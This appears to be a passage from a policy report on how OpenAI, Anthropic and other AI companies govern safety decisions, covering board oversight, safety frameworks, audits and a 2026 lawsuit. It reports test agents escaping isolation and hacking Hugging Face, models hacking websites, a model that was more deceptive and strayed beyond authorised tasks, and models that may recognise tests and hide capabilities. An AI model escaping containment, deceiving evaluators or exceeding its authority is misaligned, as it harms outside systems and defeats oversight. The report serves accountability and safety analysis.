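How much the two cases prove depends on which models the committee held up, for how long, and over what concerns, none of which he or OpenAI has made public. Holding back a flagship model for two months would show more independence than asking for three more days of testing. The absence of pushback is also ambiguous, because executives may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for what they could easily give. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the two cases, since it came in September 2026, after the testimony.

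### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were running on experimental models that OpenAI had not released, so the committee could not have prevented the attack with its best-known power, which is to halt a release. Its broader authority covers how OpenAI develops models and lets it demand safeguards. The committee could have used that authority to prevent the attack, but only if it had known that something was wrong.

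OpenAI's employees had several warnings. Not For Private Gain pieced together this sequence from the company's own disclosures and from press reports:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| May | A team notices unexpected activity by agents but does not understand its significance |
| June 27 | Responders link suspicious activity to a security evaluation and advise that stopping it "was not required" |
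| July 4 | An internal server crashes because of the agents, and the company patches it |
| July 7 | The company resumes the evaluations |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models had carried out the attack. It has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

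OpenAI has not said whether the SSC heard about any of the warnings before the attack, and nobody outside the company knows. The right remedy depends on the answer. Employees who did not understand what they were seeing may have had nothing to report to directors, in which case the committee's only failure was that it had no way to find out for itself. If someone did tell the committee in June, its members would have to explain why they let the tests resume.

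After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, and The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that outside advisers also took part. OpenAI published its findings on August 26, restarted its largest training run two days later, and in early September released Astra, a new model that it thought might have critical hacking capabilities. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that the committee has the final say over releases such as Astra, so it presumably approved this one within weeks of the attack. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked what he thought of its approach to safety.

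The only publicly known change to the SSC was a new member. The company changed its testing more visibly. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. In November, researchers from four outside organisations began working inside the company to evaluate its models and its monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

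### California goes to court

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both OpenAI and the Foundation, the nonprofit the state had relied on to supervise the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI kept testing models it knew to be dangerous after signs that its agents had escaped, and attributes this to a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If the allegations are true, the rule that directors consider only the mission had little influence on the people running the tests.

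The state wants a court to order changes and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the conduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. For a company valued at $852 billion, the orders probably matter more than the penalties.

Part of the dispute is about what OpenAI disclosed. Xinhua reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta's office also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. A year earlier, the office had negotiated quarterly meetings with executives and a promise of timely information, but by its own account, those rights did not get it a full list of incidents.

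OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He has a point about the other laboratories, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into outside systems during testing, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. In his reply, Pusateri did not address what the nonprofit's directors knew.

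### Part-time directors without known staff

SSC members have other jobs and oversee a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

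Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers. The nonprofit doesn't need to duplicate the company's laboratories, because a committee can supervise without running its own experiments. Audit committees at most large companies work this way, but they rely on outside auditors to check the accounts. The SSC has no publicly known equivalent that reports to it.

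Under the California agreement, the company must lend the Foundation the employees, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A lack of money therefore would not justify understaffing the committee. The weakness of borrowing employees is that they return to managers whose work they have been checking. The committee could avoid this by hiring its own staff, whom the Foundation could easily afford to pay, since its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion.

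### Directors who sit on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also serve on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. If the Foundation considered dismissing the company's directors for neglecting safety, most of those voting would be voting on their own dismissal. As Foundation directors, these nine serve only the mission, but as company directors they must also weigh stockholders' returns on matters outside safety and security.

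Some overlap between the boards is useful, because directors who attend the company's meetings know its plans, and a wholly separate board might learn of them too late. But the Danish companies that Hansmann and Thomsen studied did better when their foundations kept some distance from management, and there is very little distance between OpenAI's two boards.

Only Altman works for the company, so its other directors are independent by the narrowest test. But Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten Foundation directors serving in September with commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers. The agreement lets the company's board decide whether such a link compromises a director's judgment. It also requires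 directors who sit on both boards to take a yearly course on their separate duties, which may help them notice a conflict but does not remove it.

The Foundation's answer relies largely on the people it has added. On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was one of Anthropic's first trustees, to its board and to the SSC. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. The Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said its governance is stronger with people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions.

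Christiano's own statement supports that description. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He wrote that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet judge the SSC that way, because they know of its decisions only through Kolter's brief testimony.

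Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. He and Kolter could be outvoted on the committee. When Kolter became chair in 2024, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all of whom now serve on both boards. If those three are still on the committee, they outnumber Kolter and Christiano, who do not sit on both boards, by three to two.

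### What counts as safety and security

The committee's right of approval and the rule that directors consider only the mission both apply to "safety and security", a term OpenAI has not publicly defined. A board resolution from September 2024 sets out the committee's authority, and the contract between the Foundation and the company should detail the committee's right of approval, but neither document is public.

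The rule's wording plainly covers the release of a model that could help someone build a weapon. It is less clear whether it covers a military contract, a cut to the monitoring budget, or a decision to resume tests after a server crash. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. The group doubts that the rule covers lobbying against a safety law, though such lobbying could affect the public as much as many releases do.

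A narrow reading would weaken both safeguards. If executives classify a decision as commercial, they need not take it to the committee, and the company's directors may again weigh profit. OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the relevant clauses. California's attorney general should already have the contract, because the agreement requires OpenAI to provide it.

### The deadlines of October 2026

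OpenAI had a year from the restructuring to ensure that at least one Foundation director besides Kolter served only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics that marks the agreement's first anniversary, calls the appointment the bare minimum. That is a fair description of the change in board membership, since the Foundation added a director but moved nobody off the company's board, so nine people still sit on both. It is less fair to the choice of Christiano, since few candidates could have brought more relevant knowledge to the SSC.

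The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. Counting from the restructuring, the first report was due around the end of October 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. The agreement doesn't give a calendar date, so OpenAI might argue that it still has time.

A report could resolve several open questions with little effort. Not For Private Gain recommends that it cover when the SSC has delayed a model, what staff the committee has, how it learned of the year's incidents and how directors manage their divided loyalties. The agreement requires none of this detail, and a report about scientific discoveries and charitable grants might satisfy its wording.

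### If OpenAI lists its shares

O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that in June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary documents for a stock market listing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of share sales. The company had not decided when to list and thought it might "be a while". In August its finance chief told employees it would go public in 2027 or sooner.

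A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control. The Foundation would keep its Class N stock and its power to appoint directors unless it agreed to give them up, and it would have to notify California's attorney general before agreeing to reduce those rights. The contract that gives the SSC its right of approval should also survive a sale of shares. But Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's rights and the SSC's would both remain, and an investment bank preparing the sale might press for simpler terms.

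Dilution is a more gradual threat. The Foundation owned 26 percent of the company in October 2025. If each share carries one vote, removing a director over the Foundation's opposition would require 90 percent of the remaining shares to reach two-thirds. After OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, the Foundation's stake may have fallen to about 22 percent, which would lower that figure to 86 percent. At 15 percent, it would be 78 percent. Stockholders still could not choose the replacements, but a director who had opposed a profitable release would have more reason to fear removal.

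Selling shares to the public would also force OpenAI to explain who controls it, as it did Anthropic. A prospectus might finally disclose what the SSC can approve and who sits on it. Once the shares were trading, investors would price in every release delay within hours of hearing about it. Employees, who defeated the board in 2023, would also see what each delay did to the value of their stock.

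The Foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI's share price because most of its wealth is OpenAI stock, and it will receive more stock if the shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this bonus could bias the SSC toward speed. The agreement forbids SSC members to consider such gains when they review a model, but they also sit on the board that decides how much the Foundation can afford to give away.

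## How evaluation results become a decision to train or release a model

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, executives ordinarily decide whether a model is safe enough to develop further, use or sell. They follow their company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) at Anthropic and the Preparedness Framework at OpenAI. Anthropic's directors usually hear of the decision afterwards. OpenAI's directors have a stronger right to step in, but both boards depend on employees and executives to interpret the test results first.

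### From tests to approval at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains four capability thresholds, the points at which the company thinks AI becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

| Threshold | What would meet it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
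| Known chemical or biological weapons | A model can significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Filter dangerous answers, restrict access, pay people who find ways past the filters, and tighten security |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A model can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to create a new weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats |
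| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A model has enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | Report on the model's capabilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the level of risk |
| Automated research and development (R&D) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Research stronger security, log AI development, assess alignment and attack its own safeguards |

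Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that hacking is not on the list, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify.

The right-hand column lists only what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what its competitors do. The RSP also recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

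Claude Fable 5.1 recently went through this system. Anthropic employees tested its abilities in each area, and the company published the findings when it released the model. Anthropic was somewhat uncertain of its judgment on biology and kept the safeguards it had used for Fable 5. On automated R&D, it found the model well below its human researchers, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached the same conclusion from its own testing. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

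The RSP's full procedure applies to the Risk Report, Anthropic's periodic assessment of the catastrophic risks of its models and whether the benefits justify them. It has four steps:

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, read the report together with the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead.
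4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust.

Directors and trustees are therefore normally informed after approval, but both bodies must approve a case that relies heavily on marginal risk.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with every model. Fable 5.1 came out after the August 2026 report, so Anthropic released it based on a shorter assessment. The company must also publish a risk analysis of any new public model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves such deployments, and the RSP includes no board vote before an ordinary release.

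Directors who object after reading the report can still replace the chief executive or order the company to withdraw the model. But by then customers may have built products on it, so withdrawing it would cost more than delaying its release would have.

Anthropic's board votes in advance on changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board also had a role in testing until October 2024, when Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

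The August report shows how much the final rating depends on judgment. Anthropic raised the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but changed the rating because it had become less certain. This is a cautious response to uncertainty, but the RSP does not give a probability for either rating or specify which rating would stop a release, so directors have no agreed threshold to hold executives to.

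### Advice, decision and reversal at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it must also reduce the risks during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

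After OpenAI employees test a model, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group recommends what safeguards the model needs, and top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse one or order a different course.

As written, this process is close to Anthropic's, since executives decide and directors can intervene afterwards. But the SSC seems to get involved earlier in practice. Its contractual right of approval would mean little if it saw models only after release, and Kolter testified that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed some models. The Safety Advisory Group is in a weaker position because its members work for the people who can reject their advice.

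In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document with a narrower purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) says it explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

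The newer framework, however, covers at least as many dangers. Its risk tiers include hacking, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and manipulation is not among the three capabilities the Preparedness Framework tracks. It also covers incident reporting and who is responsible for managing risk. The division between the two documents matters because a regulator would probably find it harder to enforce a promise that OpenAI makes only in the Preparedness Framework.

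Both documents appear to be the latest versions. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker, detected only a formatting change to the newer framework's web page in September 2026.

### Other companies

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI also left these decisions to management in the frameworks they published in 2025. At Google DeepMind, internal councils reviewed and approved the response when a model approached a dangerous capability. A leadership team at Meta could approve a release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Microsoft gave the final decision to executive officers or their delegates.

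xAI assigned particular risks to named "risk owners" among its employees but was less clear about who could stop a release. Its founder, Elon Musk, has since said that the company has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety, as Mowshowitz recounts. If everyone is responsible, it is hard to tell whose objection would halt a model. These companies revise their frameworks often, so the details may have changed since 2025.

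In late 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on practice in other safety-critical industries. No company scored above 35 percent overall.

The 12 companies scored especially poorly on governance. Three had oversight by a risk committee of the board, and the other nine scored 10 percent or less on that criterion. Ten scored zero on oversight by a body outside the board, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

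SaferAI graded what companies had written in their frameworks, so a low score does not prove that a company's directors ignore catastrophic risk. A board might have a risk committee that the company's framework doesn't mention, or a framework might describe a committee that rarely meets. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the RSP, so its grades do not describe the version now in force. Still, executives under pressure can more easily leave directors out of a decision if the company hasn't written down the directors' role.

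### Two models OpenAI held back

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). A model at that level could, for example, find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and write working attacks without human help. According to *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026), the company paused some internal work on Astra while it put stricter safeguards in place.

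Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company was strengthening the security of its research environments, its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and its alignment research. OpenAI released Astra in early September, about a month after the first warning.

In this case a test result changed a model's development as well as its release, and OpenAI acted before it was sure the model had crossed the threshold. Both count in the framework's favour. But OpenAI paused only some of the work. Outsiders also don't know whether the Safety Advisory Group, the executives or the SSC proposed the pause, so they can tell little from this episode about whether the procedure would have worked with less cautious executives.

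Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

Shelving a finished model so close to its launch is stronger evidence of restraint than a partial pause in development, though the commercial damage was probably limited because GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. GPT-6.1 failed because of how it tended to behave, which the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical capability levels don't measure, so OpenAI's leaders apparently applied a standard beyond those levels. That reflects well on their judgment in this case, but it gives directors and the public less to hold them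 to in future decisions.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

On November 10, 2026, ten days before its share sale closed, Anthropic told investors that it had met the RSP's automated-R&D threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing. Anthropic based its finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

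Those statements are compatible because the threshold can be met in two ways. One is to have models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at no more than five times the cost. The other, which Anthropic relied on, is an observed or expected doubling of the pace of AI progress. The company compares that pace with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

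Doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly gain, because progress compounds. In the RSP's example, a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency with which it is used, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year brings two years' progress, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which normally takes three years.

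Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as time to think of them. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if both inputs matter about equally and computing power doesn't speed up, finding improvements two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. She raises her rough estimate to ten times because the easiest ideas run out sooner. By the time overall progress has doubled, the daily research that directors are supposed to oversee may have sped up far more.

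Experts disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold months earlier. Its August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which had seen a private version of that report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

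Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress over the past year had been about twice as fast as in the year before. She had not seen the evidence Anthropic redacted, which included most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic's filing came four days after her essay.

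Once the threshold was met, the plans in the table above applied. The most ambitious is an "eyes on everything" system, in which Anthropic would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying conduct by employees or models. None of the plans for this threshold includes a pause, so the delay in pretraining that Amodei announced at the end of the month was a further decision by management, not an automatic result of the RSP.

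It is also unclear which existing models the finding affects. Under the RSP, a model that crosses this threshold is "highly capable", which can make outside review of a Risk Report mandatory. Because Anthropic based its finding on future models and its overall pace, it could argue that no current model qualifies. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

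### Thresholds revised as models approach them

Anthropic has repeatedly changed this threshold since it introduced it:

| Date | Change to the automated-R&D threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | It splits the threshold in two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
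| February 2026 | It rewrites the RSP and describes the acceleration as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
| April 2026 | It specifies that AI must double progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | It excludes cases in which AI speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows |

The timing of these changes gives reason for suspicion. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that it was increasingly hard to confidently rule out having crossed the older threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The July change took effect one week before the date on which METR thinks the company may already have crossed the threshold.

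In April, Anthropic ruled out reading the threshold as a doubling of researchers' productivity, and called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. If Cotra's reasoning is right, AI would double researchers' productivity long before it doubled overall progress, so that reading would have triggered the threshold much sooner.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence of the July revision. It says the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI and has proved difficult to define. If a company could never correct a badly defined threshold, it would have good reason to set only lenient ones. Anthropic also declared the threshold met four months after the revision, just before its stock market listing, which would be surprising if its only aim had been to avoid crossing it.

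Mowshowitz accepts that a company may sometimes loosen its rules on good evidence, but he thinks the bar for doing so is too low when a model is about to cross a threshold. He argues that companies should be willing to honour a threshold even when they have come to think it foolish. He expects Anthropic and its competitors to redefine any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and to act cautiously with a risky model even if it stays below one. If he is right, the written threshold does little to constrain the company, and safety depends on the judgment of whoever interprets it.

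Anthropic's board is well placed to resist convenient revisions because it must approve each new version. It could, for example, insist that a looser definition apply only to models whose training has not begun.

### Safeguards written after the threshold

Safety frameworks originally appealed to people because a company would decide what to do before it came under pressure to do something else. GovAI recounts that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The version adopted in February 2026 replaced that general commitment with plans, public goals and promises conditional on competitors' conduct.

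Anthropic says nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will reveal a future danger or which safeguards will contain it. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level of safeguards by the time it developed models that needed the current one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) now asks developers for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of giving them a fixed list of controls. An argument can fit a new model better than an old checklist can, but executives can more easily accept a weak argument than overlook a missing item on a checklist.

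OpenAI faced the same difficulty with Astra. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches Critical should not be developed further until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards for that level. When OpenAI received evidence that Astra might have reached Critical, it was still working out how to strengthen the safeguards on its own research. It then had to design protections while a valuable model was on hold, which planning ahead was meant to prevent.

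Anthropic prepared some measures for automated R&D early. By April 2026 it had launched the security research projects it had planned. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on October 6, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company completed another goal, an automated system for finding ways past the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system's findings with those of outsiders who had attacked the same filters for rewards between April and September.

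Executives who approve a model on the assumption that its filters are running need someone to check this, because a finished safeguard can be switched off. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without its bioweapon filters.

### Models at work before the review

During internal deployment, employees often give a model access to code, computing power and confidential data. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated R&D than those it has already analysed in public, its RSP gives it 30 days to publish an analysis. The requirement therefore depends on Anthropic recognising the danger, and the company can keep using the model during the 30 days.

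Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review for Claude Mythos Preview before letting the model work more broadly as an agent inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying conduct emerged only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic was most concerned about long tasks on networked computers, which are hard to test in a day. The institute concludes that companies should widen a model's access in stages, monitor the model continuously and renew its authorisation at intervals.

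That advice depends on effective monitoring. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during one evaluation, and that they hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

A company's most capable model may never face a release decision. Anthropic's August report covered an internal model called Model 2, which the company did not plan to release. On a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for internal work or thought it too dangerous to sell. In either case, directors who focus on releases would miss a model that could affect how the company builds and tests later models.

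### Tests that models may recognise

All these decisions assume that a model acts in tests much as it will in use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Passing an alignment test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model could recognise the test. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned. A safe model passes the test 95 percent of the time, and a dangerous model that doesn't recognise the test passes 20 percent of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 1 percent. But if a dangerous model recognises the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 4.7 percent.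 The report to the chief executive would show the same passing result in both cases.

Anthropic argues that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines its alignment tests. Mowshowitz replies that the problem is worst when the model is dangerous, because such a model has the most reason to hide. He also warns that employees who know what the tests measure may train models to do well on them without making the models safer.

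Researchers can look for evidence that is harder to fake. The RSP's plans for automated R&D include examining a model's internal workings and using adversarial tests to check whether Anthropic's methods of detecting misalignment work. The company also gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to review the August risk assessment. Its review included a substantive criticism that Mowshowitz also made, about training to the test. But a model as capable as those under review may share their flaws, and the RSP warns that AI systems may manipulate key evidence once they do much of the research behind risk assessments.

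## How directors get information that management does not control

Directors of an AI company meet a few times a year, usually have other jobs and cannot test a model themselves. They learn about its dangers mostly from the executives whose decisions they are supposed to judge. A board can be misinformed even if no executive lies. Executives can send a long report two days before a vote, or a warning can stop several levels below them, as may have happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. A board can get information independently of executives by employing auditors who answer to it, letting outsiders examine the company, and hearing from employees directly.

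### Auditors who answer to the board

Internal auditors work for a company but report to its board. They check whether the company's rules for controlling risk work in practice. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), the profession dates from the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, banks and public bodies.

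Risk managers call the usual arrangement the "three lines". The first line is the people who do the work and are responsible for the risks it creates. At an AI company, they are the researchers who train a model and the teams that sell it. The second line is a risk function that sets limits and challenges those teams, but normally answers to the chief executive. The third line is the internal auditors, who check everyone else. The board appoints and dismisses their head, so an executive who dislikes a finding cannot easily suppress it.

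OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles a risk function, since it challenges other teams and advises executives. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, oversees how the company carries out the RSP, and receives employees' reports of violations. An auditor would normally want different people to do these jobs, because someone who approved a release has an incentive to conclude that the approval was sound.

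Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that internal auditors could find risk controls that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warned that auditors slow a company down, that they can lose their independence to senior managers, and that their usefulness depends on their ability to recognise bad practices.

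Gomez and colleagues took up the practical questions. They found that frontier companies hired outsiders to test particular capabilities and obtained security certificates, but saw little evidence that anyone checked how the companies governed themselves or whether they followed their own safety frameworks. They sorted possible audits into three levels:

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go stale | Cost | Delay to releases |
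|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities and filters on answers are reliable | Fast | High | High |
| Surrounding systems | Access controls, logs, monitoring and response to incidents | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve or override a release, and how warnings reach them | Slowly | Low | Low |

A new way to get past a model's filters can invalidate last month's audit of that model, while the rules on who approves a release seldom change. A board with a small audit team would therefore get the most lasting information from governance audits, which examine such rules, although these audits reveal the least about what a model can do.

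Audit frequency is also a problem. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a faulty procedure could have let three models through by the time of a yearly audit. They recommend auditing different subjects at different intervals. They also favour having a head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Employees can then handle the most sensitive material, while the specialists add skills and some independence.

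### An audit of one release

Suppose a company's safety framework requires 40 tests on the finished version of every model to check whether it can help with biological weapons. The company releases a model in March, and the board's risk committee asks its auditors whether the executives followed the framework.

The auditors begin with the memo the chief executive relied on, which lists all 40 tests as complete. They then take the records directly from the testing system. These show that employees ran 34 tests on the finished model and six on a version from three weeks earlier, before the last round of training. A tester tells the auditors that she raised this with the product manager, who agreed to repeat the six tests after the launch, but nobody did. When the auditors have the six tests repeated, five give the same result as before, but on the other the released model scores above the level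 at which the framework requires stronger filters.

The auditors report the missing filters immediately. But their main finding is that nobody at the company compares the version it tests with the version it releases, so the same mistake could happen again.

The head of audit presents the audit report to the committee at a meeting without executives. The report names the person who must fix the process and sets a deadline. Executives can attach a reply but cannot edit the findings. The committee tells the chief executive to restrict the model until the filters are in place, and the auditors check the new process two months later.

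The auditors did not need to know biology to find the mistake, but without that knowledge they would not have noticed if all 40 tests were too easy.

### A chief risk officer and an outside ethics board

Auditors mostly examine decisions after executives have made them. Several researchers have proposed that AI companies also appoint a chief risk officer, a senior executive who leads risk management and takes part in decisions as they happen. American rules for large banks require this officer to report both to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. An AI company could adopt the same reporting structure and require the board's consent to dismiss the officer.

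A chief risk officer would be most useful at a company that divides its risks among many people, as xAI did with its "risk owners". If one team finds that a model is slightly better at hacking and another finds that it is slightly worse at following instructions, someone has to notice when the combination is much more dangerous than either team realises. But a chief risk officer is still an executive, and one who owns stock and works every day beside colleagues who want to release models will find it hard to object often.

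An ethics board would give people outside management the power to object. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier set out the choices a company would face, including who sits on the board, its legal form and whether its decisions bind the company. Boards at Meta and Google show how much these choices matter. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on whether a post stays up, and Meta pays for it through a separate trust. Google's advisory council on AI ethics had no such power. Employees objected to one of its members, and Google dissolved it in 2019, little more than a week after announcing it.

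To control releases, an ethics board would need a contract that bars the company from releasing a frontier model without the board's approval. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has something close to this power, though its members belong to the nonprofit's board. A wholly separate body would have fewer divided loyalties but would know even less about the company. Unless it had its own staff or auditors, it would have to rely on whatever information executives sent it.

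### What happened at banks

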